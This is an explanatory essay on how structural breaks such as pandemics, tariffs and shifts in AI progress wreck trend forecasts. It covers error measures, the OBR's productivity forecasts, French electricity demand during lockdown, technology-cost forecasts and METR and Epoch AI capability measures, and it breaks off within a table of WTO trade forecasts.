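# Forecast accuracy of trend models after structural breaks, from trade shocks and pandemics to AI progress

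## Trend forecasts and structural breaks

A time series records one quantity at successive dates, such as a country's monthly unemployment rate or the number of containers that pass through a port. A trend forecast extends the pattern in such a record into the future. It relies on the assumption that the process that produced the past figures will stay the same, which may be true for long stretches. But a pandemic, a tariff war or a new way of training AI models can change that process, and economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, define it as a permanent change in a model's parameters, which are the numbers, such as a growth rate or an average, that a forecaster estimates from past data. After a break, a model fitted to the earlier data no longer describes the series.

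Trend models risk forecast failure, meaning errors much larger than their past record implied, usually all in one direction. Crudeness alone seldom causes such failure. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) attribute it to structural breaks, especially sudden jumps in the level of a series.

### From a straight line to machine learning

The simplest trend model is a straight line, Y = a + bt, where t counts the periods and b is the growth per period. The forecaster picks a stretch of past data, called the estimation window, finds the line that runs closest to those points and extends it. The forecast horizon is how far into the future the line extends.

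A straight line suits a quantity that grows by the same amount each period. Many quantities instead grow by about the same percentage, so their graphs curve upward ever more steeply. Such a curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, so the forecaster fits the line to the logarithm of the series. With logarithms to base 2, the slope b is the number of doublings per period, and 1/b is the doubling time. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, makes a rough calculation of this kind for the S&P 500 index of American shares. Its natural logarithm rose from about 2.8 to 6.8 over the 714 months from January 1950 to July 2009, or 0.56% a month (6.9% a year). At that rate the index doubles in a little over ten years.

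A random walk with drift treats each period's change as a random step with a constant average, called the drift. The forecast for k periods ahead is the latest value plus k times the drift. The drift is usually estimated as the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them. Like a fitted trend line, this forecast is straight on a graph, but it starts from the latest value. If that value is 5 above the fitted line, the fitted-line forecast drops straight back to the line, while the random-walk forecast continues from the latest value. Nau points out that each new observation barely moves a fitted line but gives the random-walk forecast a new starting point.

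The two models also imply very different uncertainty. In a random walk the steps accumulate, and the range around the forecast widens with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as wide four periods ahead as one period ahead. The range around a fitted line hardly widens at all, because the model assumes that the series will stay near the same line. According to Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, this range is usually too narrow.

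A machine-learning model learns the shape of a trend from data instead of starting with a formula. A neural network may have thousands or billions of parameters, compared with two for a straight line. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its forecasts from a stretch of past values come close to the values that followed. Developers often train one network on many series at once so that it can learn seasonal swings and other patterns that they didn't specify. The extreme case is the time-series foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on many series and can forecast a new one without further fitting. A model with many parameters and little data may overfit, which means that it reproduces chance fluctuations along with the real pattern. Like a straight-line model, a neural network can learn only from past data.

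### Breaks and passing shocks

A hypothetical port's traffic grows by 2,000 containers a month, with normal fluctuations of about 1,000 either way. Traffic has just reached 100,000 containers a month when a tariff is imposed, a strike begins or a rival port opens.

Structural breaks include level shifts, slope shifts and changes in variance. In a level shift, which econometricians also call a "location shift", a series jumps to a new level and then grows at its old rate. In a slope shift, the growth rate changes. A change in variance makes the swings around the average path larger or smaller but leaves the path alone. A temporary shock is not a structural break, because the series returns to its old path and the process behind it has stayed the same.

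The table gives traffic in thousands of containers. It leaves out ordinary noise except under "change in variance", where the swings have grown to several thousand containers.

| Months after the event | Old trend | Level shift | Slope shift | Change in variance | Temporary shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 96 | 100 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 104 | 98 | 100 | 101 | 98 |
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
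| 6 | 112 | 106 | 100 | 120 | 112 |
| 12 | 124 | 118 | 100 | 119 | 124 |
| 24 | 148 | 142 | 100 | 152 | 148 |

In month 3, traffic is 100 in all four cases. The level shift and the temporary shock have identical figures for the first three months, so no statistical method could tell them apart from the traffic data alone. Knowing the cause might help, because a strike ends, while a shipping line that has moved its contracts to another port may never come back. The slope shift starts more gradually, with shortfalls of 2, 4 and 6, and an alert forecaster could spot that pattern. But a level shift that arrives in stages, through a tariff that rises in three steps, would produce the same three figures. The wider swings are also hard to recognise until traffic rises above the old trend, which in the table happens only in month 6. A forecaster who mistakes the slope shift for a temporary shock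 will overestimate traffic in month 24 by 48,000 containers.

A change in variance makes a forecast's stated range less accurate but does not harm the central forecast. Nau gives an example using the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. With daily data from January 1999 to August 2009, a random walk model gave a 95% range of 1.350 to 1.486 four weeks ahead. With data only from January 2008 onward, a more turbulent period, the range was 1.306 to 1.530, about 65% wider. The central forecast was 1.418 in both cases.

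### Measuring the error

The textbook chapter *Error measures* defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high; other authors subtract the forecast from the outcome. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. The mean error keeps the signs, so misses in opposite directions cancel and the result measures bias.

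If the port's forecaster had stuck with the old trend, the scores over the six months in the table would be these, in thousands of containers:

| What happened | Mean error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Slope shift | 16.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Change in variance | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Temporary shock | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Forecasts made after the level shift and after the change in variance have similar MAE and RMSE. Their mean errors differ, because every forecast after the level shift is too high. Anyone watching for breaks should therefore look at the sign of the errors as well as their size.

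Whether an MAE of 6,000 containers is good or bad depends on how hard the series was to forecast. The usual yardstick is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. *Low-hanging fruit* explains that this forecast is optimal for a random walk without drift. In the level-shift case, a naive forecast of 100 would have had an MAE of 12 over the same months, so the old trend's relative error is 6/12, or 0.5, which means that even after the break it had half the error of assuming no growth. In the slope-shift case, the naive forecast happens to be exactly right, so its MAE is zero and the relative error is undefined.

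Such problems are one reason to use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* applies this measure to data from a large forecasting competition. MASE divides the mean absolute error of the forecasts by the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts within the estimation window. For the port, the divisor is about 2, the normal monthly growth, so the MASE is 3 after the level shift and 8 after the slope shift. A value above one means that the errors were larger on average than those of the one-step naive forecasts. This does not necessarily mean that the method is poor, because the port's forecasts covered up to two years ahead and the naive forecasts only one month.

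Raw errors are a poor measure of accuracy for exponential trends because they grow with the series, so the last few dates dominate the average. Percentage errors count overestimates more heavily than underestimates. A forecast four times too high is off by 300%, while one four times too low is off by only 75%. Measuring the error in doublings, as log₂(forecast/outcome), is better because it gives these two forecasts errors of +2 and −2. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of six months and the true figure is nine, then after three years the forecast has doubled six times and the series only four. The forecast is then two doublings, or a factor of four, too high, and the series will take another 18 months to reach the level forecast for that date.

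### Out-of-sample tests

These scores are worth little if the forecaster computes them on the data used to build the model. An out-of-sample test fits the model to data up to some date and scores it on later data. In a worked example from Duke University, a random walk with drift, fitted to the first 80 of 100 invented observations, had a mean squared error of 0.89 on those 80 and 1.02 on the remaining 20. An increase of that size is normal. The mean error moved from almost zero to 0.38, which indicates a slight bias.

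The same guide recommends holding back at least a fifth of the data and not using it to choose the model. If someone tries dozens of models and keeps the one that scores best on the held-back data, they have in effect fitted a model to that data too. With only 20 observations, there is little to hold back, so the test is weak. A common remedy is to repeat the test from many starting dates, forecasting the same distance ahead each time.

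In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) advises forecasters to test a method against reasonable alternatives, ideally in the situations where they will use it. This is difficult for structural breaks, because if the years held back for testing were calm, a good score on them is no evidence of how well the method forecasts after a shock.

### Measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer's chips perform in training an AI model. It measures an input to the model, not the model's quality. Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run gives a rough count. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

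Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If one method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a given score and a later method needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. Researchers have to infer efficiency from other data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines estimates of models' capability with data on training compute to infer statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Mistakes in either input therefore carry over into the efficiency estimate.

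Capability itself has no natural unit. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, borrows one from human work. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals attempt a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Those timings were missing or unusable for 29% of the 228 tasks examined by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and an expert's estimate stands in for them. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

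log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, and α and β are the numbers to estimate. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A hypothetical model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

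Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and steady improvement could look like a change in slope while models cross that range. In May 2026 METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A jump in the series at such a point may come from the new tasks rather than the new models.

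The research group Epoch AI builds its measure from existing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into one score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and estimates all of them together from the formula

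expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

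The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. A proper out-of-sample test of an old ECI forecast therefore has to fit the trend to the scores as they stood when the forecast was made.

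## Why a break ruins a trend forecast

All forecasts have some error, and most causes of it are tolerable because they make future errors about as large as past ones. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, divide forecast error into seven sources and ask whether the errors from each average out to zero. A source whose errors don't average out makes forecasts repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low, while the others only make forecasts less precise.

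### The sources of forecast error

The examples in this table come from the hypothetical port.

| Source of error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The mean or trend changes after the forecast | A rival port takes a tenth of the traffic for good | Bias |
| Responses to other variables change after the forecast | Traffic starts to react more strongly to the exchange rate | Wider errors, sometimes bias |
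| The model has the wrong mean or trend for the past | The forecaster overlooked an earlier level shift | Bias |
| The model has the wrong variables or time lags | The model leaves out the exchange rate | Wider errors |
| The data are inaccurate | The port later revises its latest monthly count | Bias until the revision |
| The data are too few to estimate the parameters well | The effect of the exchange rate is known only roughly | Wider errors |
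| Unpredictable shocks | A storm closes the port for two days | Wider errors |

In a stable world, a model that omits a relevant variable can be inaccurate for decades without any forecast failure. Suppose that the exchange rate affects the port's traffic and the forecaster doesn't know it. Castle and colleagues write such an outcome as y = θ + β(z − κ) + noise, where θ is the mean of the series, z is the overlooked variable, κ is the mean of z and β is the strength of its effect. In some months z pushes traffic above the forecast and in others below it, but z − κ averages zero, so leaving it out causes no bias. The errors are larger than they would be if the model included z, but they were equally large in the past, so the model's record already reflects them.

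If the forecaster knows the exact equation but θ changes on the day of the forecast, every later forecast is wrong, on average, by the full change in θ until someone updates the estimate. If only β changes, the errors may vary more but still average zero.

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, show how unequal the effects of different breaks can be, using a simulated system of two variables that each depend on the previous values of both. In one run they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, but kept both variables' means the same. The graph looks almost identical to one with no change. In another run they moved only the means, by three standard deviations, and the change was easy to see.

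Omitting a variable from a model can do no harm for years, then ruin its forecasts when that variable changes. The same article describes a model of M1, a measure of the British money supply that includes current accounts. The model had held steady for almost a decade, but it had no term for the interest paid on M1, because that rate was zero until a change in the law in 1984. Interest then made these accounts more attractive to hold. The model, fitted to data up to mid-1985, predicted repeated quarterly falls in inflation-adjusted M1 during its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes over the next four years lay outside the model's 95% ranges.

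Clements and Hendry also think forecasters worry too much about overfitting as a cause of forecast failure, except when there are very few data points for the number of variables. They take mistakes about trends more seriously, because leaving out a trend or estimating its slope badly produces an error that grows with every period ahead.

### The pull of an old mean

Most economic forecasting models contain some mean to which the forecast returns, such as a normal growth rate or savings rate. A single equation is enough to show why that causes trouble, and Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, use one as a miniature of the large model behind Britain's official forecasts. If m is the mean, y is the latest value and a share r of any gap between them survives each period, the forecast h periods ahead is

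m + rʰ(y − m)

With r = 0.5, the forecast closes half the remaining gap every period. Now let the mean fall by d without the forecaster noticing. The series heads for its new mean, m − d, and its expected value h periods ahead is

(m − d) + rʰ(y − m + d)

Subtracting this from the forecast leaves an expected error of

d(1 − rʰ)

This error is positive for every h, so the forecast is too high at every distance ahead (after a rise in the mean, it would be too low). With r = 0.5, the error is 50% of d one period ahead, 75% two periods ahead and 87.5% three periods ahead, and it keeps rising towards d.

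The result does not depend on the latest value y, so it is the same whether the series is still near its old mean or settled at the new one long ago. New data therefore don't help while the model keeps the old m. In the table, the mean falls from 10 to 6 just after period 0, again with r = 0.5 and no noise.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 |
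| Forecast made in period 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forecast made in period 1 | | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.88 |
| Forecast made in period 2 | | | 8.5 | 9.25 | 9.63 |
| Forecast made in period 3 | | | | 8.25 | 9.13 |

Each of these forecasts is 2 too high one period ahead and 3 too high two periods ahead. By period 3, the forecaster has seen three large errors and is about to make a fourth of the same size.

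Re-estimating the mean after a break corrects the forecast only slowly. A plain average of 100 observations from before the break and 10 from after it has moved one eleventh of the way to the new mean. Castle and colleagues point out that a single shift can alter many equations in a large model, and that it may take many periods to find out which parameters changed.

When the pull is weaker, the error grows more slowly as the forecast looks further ahead. With r = 0.9, the error is only 10% of d one period ahead but 65% ten periods ahead. A model like this could pass a test on next quarter's figures and still be badly wrong about the next few years.

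### Hedgehog charts

When each forecast in that table is drawn as a line starting from the outcome on the forecast date, the lines stick out from the series like spines. Castle and Hendry call such pictures hedgehog graphs in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?* Their two examples are British productivity and euro-area core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as food and energy. In both, the official forecasts were systematically wrong for long periods after a level shift.

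The British forecasts come from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose figures determine how much a chancellor can spend without breaking the government's borrowing rules. Castle, Hendry and Martinez plot its forecasts of output per hour worked from 2010 onward, each running up to five years ahead. The forecasts rise well above actual productivity, as if growth were about to return to its rate before the 2008 financial crisis. A later statement, *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026), traces the pattern to a model the Treasury built in the 1970s, which keeps returning forecasts to the old trend.

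Here the growth rate dropped to a new mean. A slope shift in a series is a level shift in its growth rate, so the formula above applies to the growth rate, and the growth errors add up in the forecast of the series itself. Suppose normal growth falls from 2% to 0.5% a year and r = 0.5. The growth forecasts are too high by 0.75 percentage points in the first year, 1.13 in the second and about 1.45 by the fifth. By then the forecast for the level of productivity is about 6% too high.

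The equations may not be the only cause of the errors in the charts, because the OBR's staff adjust the model's output by judgement and may have believed that productivity would recover. But the errors were partly avoidable. A method that projects from the average of the previous two years, using only the data available at the time, had smaller errors for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead in the pre-pandemic comparison, and more than about ten quarters ahead when the comparison runs to 2025. The method is the critics' own, so the size of the gain warrants some caution.

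### A fitted line and a random walk after a break

Trend models can retain an old level or slope in much the same way. In a hypothetical example, a series has doubled twice a year for ten years. One forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of all 120 monthly values, and another uses a random walk with drift.

On the day of the forecast, growth rises from 2 to 3.5 doublings a year. Both forecasters project that it will stay at 2. After one year their forecasts are 1.5 doublings too low, so the outcome is 2.8 times what they predicted. After two years they are 3 doublings too low, and the outcome is eight times what they predicted. Neither method could have done better, because the past data contained no sign of the change.

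The methods' forecasts diverge once the data include the break. The next table gives the errors, in doublings, of forecasts made a year after a break. The level shift is a sudden jump of one doubling, and the slope shift is the same rise from 2 to 3.5 doublings a year. A minus sign means the forecast is too low.

| Break one year earlier | Method | 1 month ahead | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
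| Level shift | Line fitted to all the data | −0.63 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Level shift | Random walk with drift | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Slope shift | Line fitted to all the data | −1.32 | −2.65 | −4.10 |
| Slope shift | Random walk with drift | −0.11 | −1.35 | −2.70 |

After the level shift, the fitted line is still more than half a doubling too low because nine of its ten years of data come from the old level. The random walk starts from the latest value, so it already includes the shift. However, the jump slightly inflates its estimated drift, and the resulting error grows the further ahead it forecasts.

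Both methods forecast poorly after the slope shift. The series has been pulling away from the fitted line for a year, so the line is already 1.3 doublings too low when the forecast begins, and two years ahead it is too low by a factor of 17. The random walk starts in the right place, but its drift is still only 2.15 doublings a year because it averages nine years of old growth with one year of new growth. Its two-year forecast is too low by a factor of 6.5, only slightly better than the factor of eight for a two-year forecast made on the day of the break. A random walk with drift protects well against level shifts but poorly against slope shifts, at least with a long estimation window.

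A model with an outdated mean misses by about the same amount each period, while a trend line that isn't refitted after the slope changes misses by more and more. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, use runs of growing errors with the same sign to estimate the new trend.

However, some technologies normally advance in jumps, so a jump does not prove that a trend has broken. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components and looked at three-year periods that began with an advance in the best available performance. On average, that first advance made up 79.3% of the period's total improvement, measured in logarithms. Starting every period with an advance raises this share, but it is still high. In such a series,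 a jump followed by a long pause is normal, and a forecaster who treats each jump as a new trend will usually be wrong. Adding data on products and competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts of the next advance.

### How error grows when the trend holds

Forecasts get worse with distance even if nothing breaks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast this should happen for the costs of technologies, which tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which on average forecast better than a fitted line, especially over short periods. Let n be the number of past yearly changes in the estimation window, K the estimated standard deviation of those changes and h the number of years ahead. Then

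expected value of (error / K)² = (n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)

The h in the last bracket comes from random shocks, which accumulate from year to year. The h²/n comes from error in the estimated drift. Doubling the forecast horizon doubles the effect of that error on the forecast, which quadruples its square. More data shrink this term but not the h term. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate, and it matters only when n is small. With five yearly changes, the typical error five years ahead is √20, or about 4.5, times a normal year's fluctuation. With 20 yearly changes, it is about 2.6 times.

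Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. At every possible date, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by K so they could pool the errors from very different technologies.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every distance. The formula assumes that one year's surprise is unrelated to the next year's, whereas in the data good years tended to follow good years. Adding that correlation to the model, with a strength of 0.63, gave a close match, but Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. A direct estimate from the cost data gave 0.25, too low to account for the errors. They attributed the difference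 to short data series, which make the correlation hard to measure. Breaks in some of the trends could also have contributed.

From 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction for correlation, the same calculation gives about 1%. Their central forecast has done well so far. Extending the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt at the earlier rate of decline gives about $0.30 for 2023. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) give a typical module cost for that year of $0.26 (in dollars of a slightly later year).

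For this test, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. They report that removing various data made little difference to the results, but a sample of technologies that kept improving is bound to favor a method that assumes continued improvement.

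Switching to another trend model offers little protection against a break. For technology costs, the main alternative to a time trend is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods' errors mostly have the same sign and a similar size. Production has usually grown exponentially, so the two methods have given nearly the same forecasts.

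A trend can also bend without any shock. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. They expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. Both parts of a solar plant's cost have been falling by about 12% a year, and they expect solar power to reach about $8 by 2050. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of total wind costs would miss wind's slowdown, which happens even though each component keeps to its past trend.

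### Why the stated ranges are too narrow

Forecasters often publish a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Clements and Hendry (2008) object that the standard calculation includes only the uncertainty a forecaster can quantify, namely future shocks of the usual size and uncertainty about the estimated parameters. It does not account for changes in the parameters themselves.

Suppose, for example, that a series grows by 2 doublings a year, the standard deviation of its yearly changes is 0.5 doublings, and the forecaster has ten of those changes. By the formula (leaving out the fraction in front), the error two years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.77 doublings, so the 95% range is about 1.5 doublings either way. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the slope shifts by 1.5 doublings a year right after the forecast, with up and down equally likely. If it shifts,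 the series will be about 3 doublings off the old trend two years later, almost certainly outside the range. Taking both possibilities together, the supposed 95% range contains the outcome only 77% of the time.

With the possible break included, the standard deviation of the forecast error is twice what the formula gives at two years and 2.6 times at five. A longer record improves the estimate of the old slope but doesn't reduce the chance that the slope will change. A long, smooth history can even make the forecast more misleading, because the formula turns it into a very narrow range.

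Some analysts allow for surprises by assuming "fat tails", meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. This widens the forecast range, but Clements and Hendry point out that an extreme draw is different from a level shift. After an extreme draw, the next value will probably be back near the old centre and could even be extreme in the other direction. After a level shift, later values will be near the new level, so assuming fat tails can account for one very bad quarter but not for five years of errors on the same side.

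Farmer and Lafond have a partial answer. Their data contain several clear breaks, and they checked the formula against actual errors, so their results already include the damage from those breaks. They think breaks in technology costs are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is a good argument for basing ranges on the past errors of many similar series. It does not help someone who calculates a range from a single series that has never had a break, and even the pooled ranges are reliable only to the extent that the new technology resembles the old ones.

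### Breaks before and after the forecast date

No method that relies on past data can account for an unforeseen break that comes after the forecast is made. Clements and Hendry (2008) conclude that no test on past data can reveal in advance that a forecast will fail in this way. Their 2010 chapter shows that even methods designed to adapt quickly are as biased as any other when such a break occurs. Those methods have an advantage only in forecasts made after the break.

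In the table of forecasts around a falling mean, a naive forecast made in period 0 repeats the value 10 and misses by 2, 3 and 3.5 over the next three periods, the same errors as the model that returns to its old mean. A naive forecast made in period 3 is 6.5, which is too high by only 0.25 one period ahead, whereas the other model is still too high by 2. However, a method that adapts quickly by following the latest value also follows its noise. Clements and Hendry concede that their own fast-adapting device "does not really 'forecast'" and instead tracks outcomes after the event.

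Someone judging a failed forecast should therefore first check whether it was made before or after the break. A single miss caused by a later break is weak evidence against the method, though it may be good evidence that the stated range was too narrow. Successive forecasts that miss in the same direction, as the OBR's did, are much stronger evidence against the method.

The same distinction can reverse the ranking of methods in an out-of-sample test. Clements and Hendry (2008) cite a comparison between the model of Norway's central bank and a simple method that adapts quickly to shifts. When all the forecasts started from one date and ran for 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the simple method worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three shorter periods, each with a new starting date, the simple method came out ahead. According to Clements and Hendry, using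 more starting dates makes it more likely that some fall after a shift, while the simple method's noise makes its long forecasts less accurate.

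## Which shocks damage forecasts most

The damage a shock does to forecasts depends mainly on its size, its duration, whether it also changes seasonal patterns and the links between series, and whether the past data contain anything similar. A small, lasting shock can do more damage than a large, brief one. If a series runs 20% below its forecast for three months and then recovers, the shortfall adds up to 5% of a normal year's total. If the series instead grows by 1.5 percentage points a year less than forecast, the cumulative shortfall reaches about 4.5% of a normal year's total after two years, 9% after three and 22.5% after five.

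Most forecasts of monthly or hourly data rely on seasonal patterns, so a shock that changes those patterns can cause large errors. Suppose hotels in a region normally sell 100,000 nights in February and 300,000 in August. A forecaster who sees February sales fall by 10% might also cut the August forecast by 10%, to 270,000. If foreign visitors, who come mostly in summer, then stay away and August sales are only 120,000, the forecast is more than double the actual figure.

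A model can estimate the effect of an event only if its estimation window contains a similar event. A retailer's sales data include many Christmases, but in February 2020 no European electricity company had data from a national lockdown.

### Tourism and electricity in the pandemic

Portuguese tourism had a stable seasonal pattern until the pandemic broke it in 2020. *Tourism forecasts after COVID-19* (Mueller et al., 2024) compared forecasts from competing time series models on Portugal's regional data. Every method's forecasts broke down significantly, although the change in tourism proved temporary. Some methods broke down more than others, which changed their ranking, especially in the worst-hit regions. The most accurate method on data up to 2019 was therefore not necessarily the most accurate in 2020.

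During the pandemic, regions that relied more on domestic visitors had much smaller falls in tourism and smaller seasonal shifts. Forecasters could have known before 2020 which regions depended on foreign visitors, but not that borders were about to close. Mueller and colleagues also discuss simple adjustments to the data that reduce the pandemic's effect on later assessments of forecasts. These help researchers compare methods fairly, but are made after the event.

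In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested a model that forecasts French electricity demand. Their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses this kind of model as its main forecasting tool. The model adds up separate effects for day of the week, time of year, temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted it to data from 2012 to August 2019 and scored it on three later periods. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of demand.

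| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model, corrected for its recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Time series model using past demand only | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model, with every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |

In the first month of lockdown, the standard model's error was about 3.5 times as large as before. Its lead over the simple time series model shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.6. All three versions of the standard model used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their errors would have been somewhat larger in practice.

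The standard model received the latest demand figures every day but kept overestimating demand, partly because the lockdown changed the weekly pattern as well as the level. Demand normally rises sharply from Sunday to Monday as businesses open, and the model had been fitted to data with this pattern. During the lockdown, demand on every day of the week resembled a Saturday's, so a forecast for Monday based on Sunday's demand was too high. When Obst and colleagues re-estimated the model on lockdown data, the coefficients that changed were those linking each day's demand to that of earlier days. The effect of the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays.

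Italy's national lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues used it as a precedent. They measured how the lockdown had changed the coefficients of an Italian model and applied the same changes, scaled for country size, to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the adjusted model had an RMSE of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month, and from 16 April onward the adjusted model's average error was 6.09%, nearly twice that of the standard model.

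Versions of the model that adapted to new French data did better, but even the best had an error of 2.73% in the first month, about twice the normal figure. Machine-learning models fitted to pre-pandemic data had the same problem.

### Mistaking a temporary drop for a lasting one

A forecaster looking a year ahead has to decide how much of the latest change will last. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tests a model that forecasts hourly demand up to 52 weeks ahead in 24 European countries. One part of the model tracks the current level of demand, after adjusting for weather, holidays and season, and holds that level constant for the whole year.

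Each week, the model moves its estimate of the level about a third of the way toward the latest data. If demand drops and stays down, the model has absorbed 80% of the drop after four weeks and 96% after eight. The first French lockdown lasted about eight weeks, so a forecast made at its end would have extended nearly all of the drop into the following spring. Actual demand rebounded soon after restrictions ended and came close to its old level, and the forecasts stayed far too low for much of the year.

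The researchers compared this model with one that ignores changes in level and one that uses the dates of all the lockdowns, which nobody knew at the time. The table gives the mean absolute error in gigawatts over 100 forecasts, with starting dates drawn from a period of about four years.

| | Tracks the level | Ignores changes in level | Knows the lockdown dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.76 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
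| Germany | 2.32 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

In France, tracking the level made the forecasts worse on average, and knowing the lockdown dates did not fully correct this. In Germany, tracking the level helped slightly. The lockdowns cut demand by an estimated 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, so treating the drop as lasting did more damage to the French forecasts. The researchers still advise against ignoring the level, because demand drifts for economic and social reasons and a model that ignores this would miss lasting changes. They suggest letting the estimated change fade over the forecast, or combining models that make different assumptions about how long it lasts.

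### Trade forecasts in 2019 and 2020

The World Trade Organization (WTO) forecasts growth in the volume of world goods trade and revises its forecasts during the year. For 2019 and 2020, it had to deal with a US-China tariff dispute and then the pandemic. The errors in this table are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Year forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
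|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | April 2019 | 2.6% | −0.1% | +2.7 |
| 2019 | October 2019 | 1.2% | −0.1% | +1.3 |
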